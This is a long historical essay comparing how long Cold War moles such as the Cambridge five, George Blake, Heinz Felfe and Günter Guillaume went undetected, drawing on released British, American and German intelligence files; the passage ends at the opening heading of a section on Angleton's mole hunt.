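CIA officer Harold Nicholson spied for less than two and a half years before the FBI arrested him in November 1996, the same month Carmichael interviewed Montes. Camp attributes his detection to reforms made after Ames's arrest, which required CIA officers to report their finances and foreign travel and brought FBI staff into the agency's counterespionage work. Nicholson had repeatedly failed polygraph tests, deposited large unexplained sums and met Russian officers in a suspicious pattern. In those same years,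 Montes passed her polygraph and her reinvestigation. But unlike Montes, Nicholson was paid, spied for Russia and worked for an agency that had just been humiliated, and any of these differences could explain why he was caught sooner.

Like Montes, Mariano Faget passed information to Cuban contacts. He was a senior immigration official in Miami, and FBI agents watching Cuban diplomats had seen him meet them. In February 2000 the agents told him a false story about a Cuban defector. Within minutes he telephoned a business associate with Cuban connections, and the agents arrested him days later. Montes was then in her fifteenth year at the DIA, and the FBI had still not identified her as the spy it was looking for.

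## British files on the Cambridge spies: class, friendship and trust

Soviet intelligence was recruiting young idealists who were likely to rise in government half a century before Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes. Its best-known recruits were five Cambridge men: Kim Philby, Donald Maclean, Guy Burgess, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross. They spied from inside MI5, MI6, the Foreign Office and other British institutions, and none of them ever went to prison. The popular explanation is that upper-class officials trusted men of their own kind, but the historian Richard Davenport-Hines thinks this is wrong. MI5's files on the case, now at Britain's National Archives, allow a partial test of the explanation.

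### Five men and one discovery

Arnold Deutsch, a Czech-born Soviet officer living in London under deep cover, recruited Philby in 1934, soon after Philby left Cambridge. Philby then gave Deutsch a list of other candidates, according to *The Cambridge Spy Ring* (Ericson, 2026), a book review by a CIA officer using a pen name. The five, though usually called a ring, worked largely independently, as Dunton points out in *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*, the National Archives' account of its January 2025 release.

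| | Recruited | Secret work | First suspected | Identified inside government | Known to the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim Philby | 1934 | MI6, 1940–51 | 1951 | 1962–63 | 1963 |
| Donald Maclean | 1934 | Foreign Office, 1935–51 | 1951 | 1951 | 1951 as a missing diplomat, 1955 as a spy |
| Guy Burgess | 1934 or 1935 | MI6, 1938–40; Foreign Office, 1944–51 | 1951 | 1951, after his flight | 1951 as a missing diplomat, 1955 as a spy |
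| Anthony Blunt | 1937 | MI5, 1940–45 | 1951 | 1964 | 1979 |
| John Cairncross | 1936 | Foreign Office, Treasury, Cabinet Office, Bletchley Park and MI6, 1936–51 | 1951 | 1964 | 1979, confirmed in 1990 |

The date of exposure depends heavily on whether it means discovery by MI5 or by the public. Blunt confessed to MI5 in April 1964, but the public did not learn of it until Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, named him in Parliament in November 1979. His latency is therefore 27 years if measured to his confession and more than 42 if measured to Thatcher's statement. The Reuters reporter Holden dates the public identification of Cairncross to the 1990s, although Cairncross had admitted to a British newspaper in 1979 that he had spied.

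A single discovery led to all five coming under suspicion in 1951. American codebreakers working on Venona had found that the Soviets had a source in the British embassy in Washington late in the war. The British knew of this by early 1949, and in April 1951 investigators settled on Maclean, who had served there. Philby had meanwhile become MI6's representative in Washington, where he befriended James Angleton of the CIA, and he kept the Soviets informed of the search. Burgess, who was living in Philby's basement, went back to London and warned Maclean.

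Burgess and Maclean fled on Friday 25 May 1951. Burgess's flight threw suspicion on Philby, his host, and on Blunt, his close friend. Investigators searching Burgess's flat found notes in Cairncross's handwriting. All five careers ended for the same reason, so in an estimate of how long moles last, they are closer to one observation than to five.

MI5 had an earlier chance in January 1940, when Walter Krivitsky, a Soviet defector, told it about a young man of good family who had access to Foreign Office secrets and had, he thought, been educated at Eton and Oxford. Krivitsky also described a young English journalist whom Moscow had sent to Spain. With hindsight, the first man sounds like Maclean and the second is clearly Philby, who had reported on the Spanish Civil War for *The Times*. Measured from Krivitsky's account, the identification lag was 11 years for Maclean and about 23 for Philby.

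MI5 had more excuse for missing Maclean than for missing Philby. Maclean had gone to neither Eton nor Oxford, and "a young man of good family" described much of the Foreign Office. Far fewer British journalists had covered the war in Spain, as Philby had. Social class may have protected Maclean in one way that has nothing to do with trust, by making him hard to tell apart from his colleagues.

### The case that class protected them

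Philby's career is the best evidence for the class explanation. He joined MI6 in 1940 on personal recommendation. MI5 checked its records and reported nothing against him, and a senior MI6 officer, Valentine Vivian, vouched for him because he had known Philby's father in India. A proper inquiry might have found that Philby spent months helping communists in Vienna in 1934 and married an Austrian communist there. In 1944 MI6 put him in charge of its new section for work against the Soviet Union.

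Bad behaviour did little harm to the five spies' careers. Maclean drank so heavily and smashed so much property in Cairo that the Foreign Office sent him home in 1950. He was soon declared fit and put in charge of the department that dealt with America. Burgess drew an obscene caricature of a senior CIA officer's wife and showed it to her. Ericson says that none of the five suffered any consequences for incompetence or appalling conduct.

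Philby's colleagues also stood by him after 1951. MI6 dismissed him, but many of his friends there thought MI5 was persecuting an innocent man. In December 1951 Helenus Milmo, a barrister who had worked for MI5, questioned him closely. Dunton says the 89-page transcript shows that Philby often had no answer, but he didn't confess. Milmo concluded that Philby was guilty but lacked the evidence to prove it in court.

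In October 1955 Marcus Lipton, a Labour MP, named Philby in the House of Commons as the "third man" who had tipped off Maclean. Harold Macmillan, the foreign secretary, replied on 7 November that he had no reason to conclude that Philby had ever betrayed his country. Macmillan could have said only that he had no proof of guilt, but he chose words that sounded like an acquittal. Philby called a press conference the next day to take advantage of them.

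MI6 then used Philby again, as an agent in Beirut, where he worked as a journalist from 1956. ABC News' *Queen Elizabeth II wasn't told about Soviet spy in her palace* reports that he continued to work for MI6 under suspicion, while Ericson writes that MI6 dismissed him. The accounts seem to conflict, but MI6 dismissed him and took him back five years later. When proof arrived in 1962, MI6 sent his old friend Nicholas Elliott to confront him. Philby partially confessed in January 1963 and escaped to Moscow later that month.

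Philby's second period of work for MI6 is hard to explain without friendship, but friendship after 1951 can't account for most of his career. About 28½ years passed between his recruitment in June 1934 and his confession. He spent the first six outside government and the next 11 in MI6, unsuspected. His friends' loyalty can explain at most the last 11½ years, or about 40%, and for the first half of that time he had no official access to secrets.

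Philby's closest escape owed more to his job than to his background. In September 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Turkey, offered to defect and name Soviet agents in London. He said one of them was running a counterintelligence section. MI6 gave the case to Philby, who headed its anti-Soviet section. Philby warned his handler and delayed his trip to Turkey, and Soviet officers flew Volkov and his wife to Moscow, where they were executed. In the January 2025 files, Dunton found a brief admission by Philby that he had told the Russians about Volkov. Anyone in that post could have done the same, whatever school he had attended.

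### Davenport-Hines and the meaning of "upper class"

In *Enemies Within*, Davenport-Hines (2018) argues against the class-based account of the Cambridge spies. The Week Bookshop lists three "myths" he attacks: that the spies were very posh young men rebelling against their privilege, that the establishment helped or at least protected them, and that the secret services were full of upper-class fools. He sees this account as a Soviet success in its own right, because it turned a case of communist subversion into an indictment of British society. In a review of the book, Bloodworth illustrates the view Davenport-Hines rejects with a 2016 *Guardian* article that blamed Philby's success on a service staffed by "inept upper-class twits".

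According to The Spectator Australia, he argues that none of the spies came from the true upper class, and he has a good case. Maclean's father was a Liberal cabinet minister, Philby's a colonial official, Burgess's a naval officer and Blunt's a clergyman. Cairncross's father managed an ironmonger's shop in Scotland. Ericson calls all but Cairncross "high born", which fits only if the term covers the professional middle class. Personal recommendation also doesn't explain how Maclean and Cairncross got into the Foreign Office. Both entered by competitive examination, and Cairncross came top.

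Still, the class explanation can hold without aristocrats, because it requires only that officials took a familiar school or family as evidence of loyalty, as Vivian did.

Davenport-Hines's own explanation is institutional. He argues that the officials of the 1930s valued trust for its own sake, and in *Enemies Within* he quotes the novelist E. M. Forster, who thought that people must trust one another even though they often let each other down. He also puts more weight on loyalty among men than on loyalty within a class, since women held almost no senior posts. This explanation is persuasive for Cairncross, who kept his access for 15 years although colleagues found him awkward and he never fitted in socially. For Philby, institutional trust is harder to separate from class, because colleagues trusted him partly because they knew his father.

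Private friendship probably protected the five at least as well as anything inside their departments. Flora Solomon, an old friend of Philby's, knew from the 1930s that he was doing secret work for the communists, but did not provide the proof against him until 1962. Michael Straight, an American whom Blunt had recruited at Cambridge, kept silent until 1963, when he faced a background check for a government arts post in Washington and went to the FBI. Each had known something important for about 25 years, and their silence did not depend on snobbery among British officials.

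### What vetting might have changed

Until the early 1950s, British vetting mostly meant checking a name against MI5's records and raising no objection if nothing turned up. Positive vetting then required candidates to fill in a detailed questionnaire and name referees, and investigators interviewed people who knew them.

Lomas, in *The Secret History of UK Security Vetting from 1909 to the Present*, writes that official political tests for civil servants began in 1948 and were extended to "character defects" in the early 1950s. Kathy Gonzales's 2026 review of the book stresses his finding that covert screening had been going on since the war, so the 1948 announcement was not a sudden break. The flight of Burgess and Maclean then led the government to introduce positive vetting. The defects it looked for were money trouble, drinking and homosexuality (sex between men was then a crime in Britain).

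Positive vetting was introduced too late to be used on the five. If it had existed in the 1930s, it might well have kept some of them out, since Maclean and Burgess had been open communists at Cambridge and many people remembered this. But its interviews depended on acquaintances being frank, and Straight and Solomon were not. Its character tests would have flagged Burgess and Maclean, but also many loyal officials.

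The older checks also failed to catch spies without upper-class connections. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and communist, passed them repeatedly while working on the atomic bomb. He spied from 1941 until Venona exposed him in 1949. The same poor procedure missed both him and a cabinet minister's son, so it explains the failures better than family background does.

### War, staff, courts and scandal

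Britain's alliance with the Soviet Union from June 1941 to May 1945 may also explain why nobody looked hard for Soviet spies during those years. Germany was the urgent enemy, and many people saw a communist past as youthful enthusiasm for what had become the right side. But the alliance doesn't explain how Philby and Blunt got into MI6 and MI5 in 1940, when Stalin had a pact with Hitler, or why the spies went undetected for six years after the war.

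MI5 was also very small. In the late 1930s, when Soviet intelligence was recruiting the five, it had only about thirty officers to cover Germany, British fascists and communists, which makes its early failures easier to understand. It was still short of staff when Maclean and Burgess fled in 1951. MI5 (2015) said of an earlier release of files that its surveillance had seen the two men meeting shortly before they fled. But the watchers didn't work weekends or follow Maclean home to Surrey. More watchers might have stopped the escape, but they wouldn't have helped MI5 identify Maclean sooner, because it already had his name.

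The law of evidence better explains why nobody went to prison. As in William Weisband's case, prosecutors couldn't use Venona in court, so MI5 needed Maclean to confess or to be caught with a Soviet officer. In 1951 it had only inferences against Philby. The files on Giuseppe Martelli, from the same January 2025 release, suggest that this caution was reasonable. Police arrested Martelli, an Italian physicist, in 1963 with spying equipment in his possession, but a jury acquitted him.

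The authorities gave up the chance to try Blunt in order to get a confession. Their main evidence was Straight's account, so Arthur Martin of MI5 promised Blunt that nobody would act against him if he told the truth. Davenport-Hines regards what others call a cover-up as normal procedure. That is partly fair, since an interrogator who wants the names of other spies may learn more from a talkative suspect than from a convicted one. But Blunt wasn't especially talkative. Martin thought he was still holding things back, and such doubts later added to suspicions about MI5's own chiefs.

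Fear of scandal fits the years after the confession better. Blunt had looked after the royal art collection since 1945 and kept the post until 1972. Dunton notes that the Queen was told about his case in 1973. By then Blunt was ill, and officials worried about what the press would print after his death. According to a March 1973 note quoted by Holden, she took the news "very calmly and without surprise".

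Reporters have drawn opposite conclusions from this. The ABC News headline stresses that the Queen had not been told, while Declassified UK's *Queen Elizabeth colluded in Russian spy cover-up* (2025) argues that she had suspected Blunt long before his confession and kept quiet. The note itself fits a more modest reading, that she remembered hearing in the 1950s that he was under suspicion. Keeping him on under suspicion is much easier to defend than keeping him on after a confession.

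The case of Cairncross, a shopkeeper's son, suggests that leniency was not reserved for gentlemen. He confessed to Martin in Ohio in February 1964 and, as Ericson points out, was never prosecuted, though he had no immunity. A confession made abroad without a formal caution would have been difficult to use in court. But he was treated much the same as the Queen's art adviser, except that the adviser also kept his job at the palace.

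### Blake and Prime

If class was the main protection, spies from outside the elite should have been detected much sooner. George Blake and Geoffrey Prime are the obvious comparisons, because both did serious damage from inside British intelligence.

Blake grew up in Rotterdam and Cairo. His mother was Dutch, and his father came from Constantinople and had a British passport. Blake joined MI6 in 1944 after escaping from occupied Europe. North Korean forces captured him in Seoul in 1950, and in the autumn of 1951 he volunteered to spy for the KGB. When he came home in 1953, MI6 questioned him briefly and put him back to work. He betrayed many agents and a tunnel that the CIA and MI6 were digging in Berlin to tap Soviet telephone lines.

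In 1959 a source in Polish intelligence, Michael Goleniewski, warned that Moscow had documents from MI6. Investigators cleared the officers who had seen the documents, including George Blake, and blamed a burglary at the Brussels office. Goleniewski's defection in January 1961 discredited that theory. Blake confessed in April, and a court sentenced him to 42 years in prison.

Prime was a linguist in the Royal Air Force who offered his services to the Soviets in Berlin in January 1968. That September he joined GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, where he translated Russian material. He resigned in 1977 and drove a taxi, but met the KGB again in 1980 and 1981 to pass on material he had kept. Police arrested him in spring 1982 for sexual assaults on girls, and his wife then told the police about the spying equipment in the house. He had passed positive vetting more than once.

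| Spy | Background | From first betrayal or recruitment to identification | Time spying from inside government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philby | Colonial official's son | 28½ years | 11 years |
| Blunt | Clergyman's son | 27 years | 5 years |
| Cairncross | Shop manager's son | 27 years | 15 years |
| Maclean | Cabinet minister's son | 16½ years | 15½ years |
| Burgess | Naval officer's son | 16 years | 8½ years |
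| Prime | RAF linguist from Staffordshire | 14½ years | 9½ years |
| Blake | Immigrant from the Netherlands | 9½ years | 8 years |

By the first measure, the Cambridge five lasted 23 years on average, about twice as long as Blake and Prime, who averaged 12. Most of that gap disappears when the count includes only the years they spied from inside government, which average 11 for the Cambridge five and just under nine for Blake and Prime. The five started young, before most of them had secrets to give, and the spying of three of them was not proven until more than a decade after their useful access had ended.

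The remaining difference of two years means very little, because it comes from comparing only two men with five connected ones. Cairncross, the least privileged of the five, spied from inside government for almost as long as Maclean. Melita Norwood, a secretary, lasted longer than any of them.

MI6's treatment of Blake supports Davenport-Hines's emphasis on institutions. Nobody in MI6 had known Blake's family, and he had just spent almost three years as a communist prisoner, but his colleagues trusted him because he was already one of them. They dropped him quickly once the evidence against him was good, and he had no defenders like those who spent years arguing for Philby. Social connections seem to have mattered more after an accusation than before one. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of class, though, because Blake confessed under questioning and Philby held out.

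### What the files leave out

The January 2025 release includes 21 files on Philby, 22 on Blunt and 22 on Cairncross, about whom very little had come out before. More than 100 further MI5 files followed in the autumn of 2026. *Code word Gospel* (Carey, 2026) describes one case from that release, that of a desk clerk who sold Top Secret information to Egypt and Iraq. Such releases are gradually adding obscure spies to a history dominated by famous ones.

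The files are good evidence of when MI5 suspected someone, what its officers asked and what the suspect replied. They are much weaker evidence of why colleagues trusted him, because people rarely write down that they don't suspect a colleague. MI5 says that it removes sensitive passages and withholds some documents, and it has also destroyed many old files. An independent researcher complained in Coldspur's *Special Bulletin* that the 2025 release was not Philby's personal file.

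MI6 doesn't release any of its own files, and it had Elliott's name blacked out of MI5's. This matters particularly for the question of class, because MI5 thought Philby guilty in 1951 and MI6 mostly didn't, but only MI5, which turned out to be right, has opened its records. MI6 may have had better or worse reasons than friendship for defending him.

Confessions can understate how long a mole was active. A written confession by Philby had already appeared in a 2019 release announced by Wired-Gov. The statement he gave Elliott stops in 1940, and in conversation he claimed to have spied only from 1934 to 1946, but gave no convincing reason for stopping. A researcher who believed him would undercount his years of spying by five and miss his betrayal of the search for Maclean. Markson (2025) reports in *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years* that Cairncross admitted to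 spying for the whole period from 1936 to 1951. His account is more believable, if only because he gained nothing by admitting it.

The interrogators also had their own purposes in these interviews. On 23 April 1964 Martin told Blunt that he had been through a similar scene with Cairncross "only a week or two ago". The file on Cairncross dates that interview to 16 February, more than nine weeks earlier. Martin may have met Cairncross again in between or been careless with the date. He may also have wanted Blunt to think the case was closing in on him.

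## German files on Heinz Felfe, Günter Guillaume and the West German services

West German officials often had no personal way of judging an applicant, whereas Kim Philby's colleagues knew his father. Some 2.7 million people moved from Soviet-controlled East Germany to US-allied West Germany between 1949 and August 1961, when the Berlin Wall went up. West Germany treated them as its own citizens, but their school, work and police records stayed in the East. If East German intelligence had sent one of them, it could also decide what those records contained.

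The Soviet Union or East Germany had a mole in each of three West German services at some point in the Cold War. The BND collected foreign intelligence, the BfV looked for spies and extremists at home, and the MAD protected the armed forces. The BND began as the Gehlen Organisation, which Reinhard Gehlen, one of Hitler's generals, built up for the US Army after the Second World War. The CIA took responsibility for it in July 1949, and it became a West German agency in 1956.

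### How old comrades got Felfe in

Heinz Felfe, the KGB's mole in the BND, came from Dresden and had been an officer in the SS and its intelligence service, the SD. Hechelhammer (2015), in *Eine akademische Karriere im Auftrag der Geheimdienste*, uses BND files to show that he was already informing on fellow students for the SD in 1940. From 1947 to 1950 he did similar work for the British in Bonn. He helped found a Marxist student circle to report on its members, and charged the British one mark a month for his Communist Party dues. They dropped him in April 1950, after he had double-dealt with another agency and refused to give up his SS friends.

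One of those friends, Hans Clemens, had just become a Soviet agent. The CIA's *KGB Exploitation of Heinz Felfe*, a secret study from 1969, describes how a KGB officer in Dresden told Clemens to look up old police and SD colleagues and get into the Gehlen Organisation through them. He got in about four months later, in June 1950, when Wilhelm Krichbaum, a former Gestapo officer, found him a job. In 1951 Krichbaum arranged one for Felfe on Clemens's recommendation. Felfe started that November, two months after his first known meeting with the KGB.

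Felfe joined a field base in Karlsruhe where many of the staff were former SS and SD men. They had to hide their pasts, at least formally, and former army officers looked down on them, so they formed what the CIA calls "a sort of mutual aid society". *Der BND nach Gehlen* (Bergien, Gieseke and Mühle, 2025) describes the same pattern across the service. Men with SS, SD and Gestapo records brought one another in, found posts mostly in outlying units, and sometimes stayed for decades. An attempt to remove them in the mid-1960s largely failed.

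The network protected Felfe in two ways. The organisation did not check new employees' backgrounds, so a comrade's word was enough to get him hired. After that, so many of his colleagues were hiding something that a lie about the war was weak evidence that someone was a spy. The CIA concedes that almost any inquiry into BND staff at the time would have turned up something damaging. The secrecy also gave the KGB a hold over Felfe, whose handler told him he would need Soviet protection to keep his record hidden.

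Winkler (2019), in *Maulwurf vom Dienst*, attributes Felfe's double career mainly to the Nazi era. Comradeship from that era probably explains how he got in, but other moles may also have helped him rise. The CIA suspected that Krichbaum was a Soviet agent, and was almost certain that Oscar Reile, Felfe's first chief, was one too. Reile brought Felfe to headquarters in 1953. The BND investigated Reile both before and after Felfe's arrest but found no legal evidence of treason.

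### Successes supplied by the KGB

Felfe built his reputation on a case that the KGB almost certainly staged for him. Günther Hofe, an East German publisher, had been giving the Gehlen Organisation political information. In January 1954, five months after Felfe reached headquarters, Hofe reported that he had met a KGB officer. The KGB soon asked Hofe to build a spy ring in Bonn. He agreed to act as a double agent for the West Germans, and Felfe took charge of the case.

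Hofe's KGB officers seemed to talk too much. The BND learned through him of several genuine Soviet military and East German agents, along with correct addresses and number plates from the KGB's headquarters in the Karlshorst district of Berlin. Felfe became the BND's authority on Soviet espionage. Whenever Hofe reported that the KGB was interested in a West German official, Felfe also had a reason to search German and Allied files on that person, supposedly to see whether the official was vulnerable.

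The KGB built up Felfe's reputation by sacrificing agents it did not run itself. In a later case, it let West German services arrest five spies working for Soviet military intelligence and gave Felfe a bonus.

Gehlen began steering sensitive cases to Felfe. Goda's *CIA Files Relating to Heinz Felfe, SS officer and KGB Spy* quotes a report that Felfe had for years briefed Gehlen in person on Soviet matters. The CIA estimated in 1963 that Felfe had exposed or compromised about 15,000 items.

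The CIA's study argues that an alert officer could have recognised these operations as signs of a mole, and some CIA liaison officers did find them "peculiar". It seemed odd that the KGB should go to such trouble in Bonn and end up with one ailing man in the press office who collected waste paper. But the CIA was also deceived. American estimates of Soviet nuclear strength drew on reports from another of these staged cases, and Goda shows that by 1958 the CIA was sharing details of its operations against Karlshorst with Felfe.

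### Eight years of warnings

| Date | Warning | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1953–55 | Ludwig Albert, a senior officer at the Karlsruhe base, accuses Felfe of working for the Soviets | Albert's own arrest in 1955 strengthens Felfe's position |
| February 1954 | A KGB defector reports Soviet agents called "Peter" and "Paul" in the organisation | No review of staff security |
| February 1956 | A formal inquiry asks Felfe whether he belonged to the SD | He says no, and nobody checks |
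| Early 1957 | A CIA liaison officer suggests investigating Felfe, Clemens and others | The BND files the suggestion |
| January 1958 | The British describe Felfe's dishonesty as their informant | The BND does nothing serious |
| March 1959 | Michael Goleniewski, the Polish officer who also exposed George Blake, tells the CIA of two KGB agents among BND officers who visited America in 1956 | The CIA watches Felfe but does not tell the BND until February 1961 |

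Gehlen's staff had some reason to ignore the first of these warnings. Albert denounced many colleagues, and after a search of his house, the organisation's security officers were convinced that he was a Soviet agent too. He was found hanged in his cell in July 1955. The CIA thinks the KGB may have sacrificed him to protect Felfe, though it admits this is speculation.

The 1956 inquiry is much harder to defend. Several colleagues knew that Felfe had been in the SD, and his SS record was in an Allied-controlled archive in Berlin. If the organisation had checked the record and dismissed him for lying, his access would have ended after little more than four years instead of ten. But it might well have kept him, since so many others had similar records, and dismissal would not have shown that he was a spy.

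The CIA's study criticises the Germans harshly, but the CIA was responsible for the organisation when it hired Felfe. CIA officers could have consulted the same archive, and they failed to follow up their own suspicions. In February 1957 one of them travelled to Berlin with Felfe, who went off to meet the KGB and did not return until the early hours. At breakfast, without being asked, Felfe produced two cinema tickets to account for his evening, only one of them torn. The officer wrote a special report.

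The CIA's silence from 1959 to 1961 is easier to justify, although it left Felfe in place for almost two more years. The agency's source, Goleniewski, was still in Poland, and if the CIA had warned the BND, Felfe might have learned of it and got him killed.

After Goleniewski defected, the CIA told Gehlen about the lead, and Gehlen agreed at once that Felfe was the main suspect. The lead was unusually narrow because only six BND officers had been on the trip to America. Hechelhammer's book about the trip, *Doppelagent Heinz Felfe entdeckt Amerika*, which has contributions from the American historian Kevin Ruffner, treats it as decisive in the case.

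From then on the BND worked quickly. It tapped the telephone in Felfe's weekend house and heard Clemens complaining about the cost of calling him, which made no sense if the calls were official. Felfe attributed his spending to a legacy from an aunt in America. The CIA found that the aunt was alive and found no record that she had sent any money abroad. On 6 November 1961 police arrested Felfe at headquarters and took a typed list of questions from the KGB out of his wallet.

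Felfe had lasted just over ten years. Identifying him took about eight years from Albert's accusations, but only nine months from the day Gehlen heard of Goleniewski's lead. A court sentenced him to 14 years in 1963. West Germany exchanged him in 1969, and he became a professor of criminology in East Berlin.

### Guillaume's appointment

In 1956 the HV A, East Germany's foreign intelligence service, sent Günter Guillaume and his wife Christel to Frankfurt posing as refugees. They joined the Social Democratic Party (SPD) and worked their way up its local organisation, and in 1969 he ran a government minister's election campaign there. Guillaume had no old comrades to vouch for him, but his years of party work gave him a West German past that people could check.

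Late in 1969, just after the Social Democrat Willy Brandt became chancellor, the Chancellery considered giving Günter Guillaume a job. The BND found an old report that his East Berlin publishing house had sent him west in the 1950s to make contacts in the book trade and win people over. Egon Bahr, one of Brandt's closest advisers, warned in writing that some risk would remain even if Guillaume made a good impression. Horst Ehmke, the head of the Chancellery, questioned Guillaume in January 1970. Guillaume denied everything, the BfV reported nothing against him, and he got the job.

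This was careless, but the report was about 15 years old and many loyal refugees had something similar in their files. The source of the warning may also have mattered. Bergien and colleagues note that under Gehlen the BND had given earlier, conservative-led governments information from inside the SPD's headquarters. Brandt's staff had good reason to be wary when the BND warned them about a Social Democrat.

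The BfV's more serious oversight concerned HV A radio messages to an agent connected with the SPD, which it had intercepted and decoded in the late 1950s. They included birthday greetings and congratulations on the birth of a child, and the dates fitted the Guillaume family. Checking the messages against every party member would have been hopeless at the time, but in January 1970 the BfV had one name to check. Nobody made the connection until early 1973, when an officer noticed that Guillaume's name had come up in three separate espionage cases.

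### Eleven months beside the chancellor

By then Guillaume was one of Brandt's personal aides. On 29 May 1973 the head of the BfV, Günther Nollau, reported the suspicion to the interior minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, who told Brandt the same day. The BfV wanted to leave Guillaume in his post in the hope of catching him with a courier. Brandt agreed to act as if nothing had happened, and in July he took Guillaume on holiday to Norway, where Guillaume handled secret telex messages. Markus Wolf, the head of the HV A, later said that copies of the messages never reached him.

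After the wait, police still had hardly any evidence that would have stood up in court when they came to Guillaume's door on 24 April 1974. He gave them the evidence they lacked by announcing that he was a citizen and an officer of East Germany. Brandt resigned within two weeks. In 1975, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, a court sentenced Guillaume to 13 years in prison and his wife to eight.

Two inquiries followed, one by an independent commission that the government appointed and one by parliament, which the conservative opposition had moved for. The commission's findings of November 1974 appear in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht, den die Kommission „Vorbeugender Geheimschutz" über die Prüfung von Sicherheitsfragen*. The government published them with part of a 1969 report on the state of the BND before that year. This was convenient for the Social Democrats, because conservative chancellors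 had held office throughout that earlier period. The Bundestag debated the findings of both inquiries together.

A Bundestag committee examined Guillaume's hiring, his move to Brandt's own office and the decision to keep him on as separate questions. It also traced how the interior minister, the chancellor, the head of the Chancellery and the SPD's parliamentary leader each learned that Guillaume was under suspicion. The committee's report includes a minority view.

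It is sensible to treat the decisions separately, because the last was the worst. Investigators often leave a suspect in place while they look for proof. The BND did so with Felfe for nine months, partly because a federal prosecutor had advised in October 1961 that its telephone taps were not yet usable evidence. But the BND had a task force on Felfe and was listening to his calls, whereas the BfV watched Guillaume only intermittently while the chancellor's papers were at risk. Guillaume went undetected for nearly 18 years. He spent a little over four of those years in the Chancellery, including about a fifth of that time after Brandt had been told.

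### The later moles, and Tiedge

Four other moles lasted until East Germany was collapsing or gone.

| Spy | Institution | Began | Exposure | What ended the case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joachim Krase | MAD, where he became deputy head | About 1970 | 1990, two years after his death | Disclosures from the former Stasi |
| Klaus Kuron | BfV, counterintelligence | 1981 | October 1990 | He gave himself up |
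| Gabriele Gast | BND analyst | Recruited 1968, joined 1973 | Arrest in September 1990 | A former HV A officer |
| Rainer Rupp | NATO headquarters | Recruited 1968, joined 1977 | Arrest in July 1993 | Former HV A officers and captured files |

Kuron volunteered because he needed money and could not rise further without a degree. When the HV A dissolved, the KGB offered to take him on, but he went to his own service instead. Gast fell in love with a Stasi man while researching her doctorate in East Germany and worked for the HV A throughout her 17 years at the BND. Rupp, codenamed "Topas", stopped passing NATO documents in 1989 but kept his job until his arrest.

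Some of the detail about such people comes from sources with a cause to defend. Gast wrote a memoir, and former Stasi officers have collected the recollections of other spies, as in *Top-Spione im Westen* (Eichner and Schramm, 2016). The dates of arrest are much more reliable than the accounts of motive.

Hansjoachim Tiedge led the BfV's work against East German espionage until August 1985, when he took a train to East Germany and offered what he knew. There is no good evidence that he had spied before then, so he has no detection latency to measure and doesn't belong on the lists of moles where he often appears.

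Tiedge's case shows how much trouble a service would tolerate in a senior man. He was a widower who drank heavily and was deep in debt. The Bundestag inquiry lists the loss of his driving licence, a report on his behaviour at a barbecue, tips from a neighbour who was a retired colonel, and a security interview in October 1984, after which he kept his post for another ten months.

Tiedge's defection also helped Kuron. Kuron had already betrayed BfV agents in East Germany, but arresting them could have exposed him. Once Tiedge had crossed the border, the Stasi could arrest them and let the BfV blame Tiedge.

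### What was German about these cases

West Germany was short of reliable records, which helped Guillaume. In the 1970s the BfV began to make up for this, partly, by searching population registers for the patterns that agents with false identities tended to leave. Bergien and colleagues cite the temporary successes of these searches as a reason to doubt the legend of an unbeatable Stasi. But the searches could not have found Krase, Kuron, Gast or Rupp, because they were living under their own names.

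Old-comrade networks were also specific to Germany, at least in this form, though they resemble the personal recommendation that got Philby into MI6. They can't explain later cases such as Gast's. She had no SS friends to protect her, yet she lasted longer inside the BND than Felfe did.

Other causes were much the same as in Washington or London. The BND, the BfV, the British and the Americans each held part of the evidence against Felfe or Guillaume, as different CIA offices did against Ames. A good reputation helped Felfe, as it helped Montes. Of the six moles, only Guillaume was identified mainly from West German records. The other five were exposed by a source in an Eastern service or by the collapse of the service that ran them.

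Bergien and colleagues conclude that the BND had hardly any agents in the East German party and security apparatus in the 1970s and 1980s. The Stasi arrested 104 people between 1970 and 1989 on suspicion of working for the BND, but most were West German travellers, lorry drivers and bargemen rather than recruited East Germans. Werner Stiller, an HV A officer, defected to the West in January 1979, and police arrested more than a dozen agents as a result. Krase, Gast and Rupp were not among them, because Stiller had worked in the section that stole scientific and technical secrets.

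## Records of James Angleton's mole hunt and its effect on the CIA

In December 1961, the KGB officer Anatoliy Golitsyn defected to the CIA and reported that Moscow had a spy inside the agency. James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, spent more than a decade looking for that spy and others. His staff investigated over forty CIA officers and proved nothing against any of them. Some CIA veterans think the agency was later slow to find Aldrich Ames because it was so anxious not to repeat Angleton's hunt.

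### Why Angleton expected a mole

Angleton was in his mid-twenties when he joined X-2, the counterintelligence branch of America's wartime intelligence service, in London. There he learned how the British had caught Germany's agents in Britain and used them to send false reports to Germany before the Normandy landings. The British were reading German messages, so they knew which reports the Germans believed. Angleton later reasoned that the KGB could deceive the CIA in the same way, but would need a mole in the agency to report which stories its officers doubted.

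The Soviet services had run large deceptions before. In the 1920s the Soviet secret police controlled a sham monarchist underground, the Trust, which deceived Western intelligence services. In the late 1940s Soviet and Polish officers did much the same with WiN, a supposed Polish resistance movement, until they revealed the hoax in 1952. The embarrassment helped persuade the CIA to set up Angleton's staff in 1954.

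Kim Philby's betrayal was more personal for Angleton. *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (Hoffman and Ostermann, 2014) contains the proceedings of a 2012 conference where Angleton's friends and critics debated his record. Barry Royden, a former senior CIA counterintelligence officer, said there that Angleton had shared many of the agency's Soviet secrets with Philby between 1949 and 1951. Tennent Bagley, who had worked on Soviet operations and stayed friends with Angleton, denied that Angleton had given away so much. We can only guess how much the experience changed Angleton, but it gave him good reason to think that a trusted CIA officer could be a KGB agent.

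Angleton also had recent evidence. Between 1959 and 1963 the Soviets arrested important American sources, and KGB moles were discovered in the British and West German services. In *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, Robarge (2009), the CIA's chief historian, thinks Angleton was justified at that point in presuming that the KGB had penetrated the CIA as well, but criticises how he searched for the mole.

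### Golitsyn's leads and Nosenko's confinement

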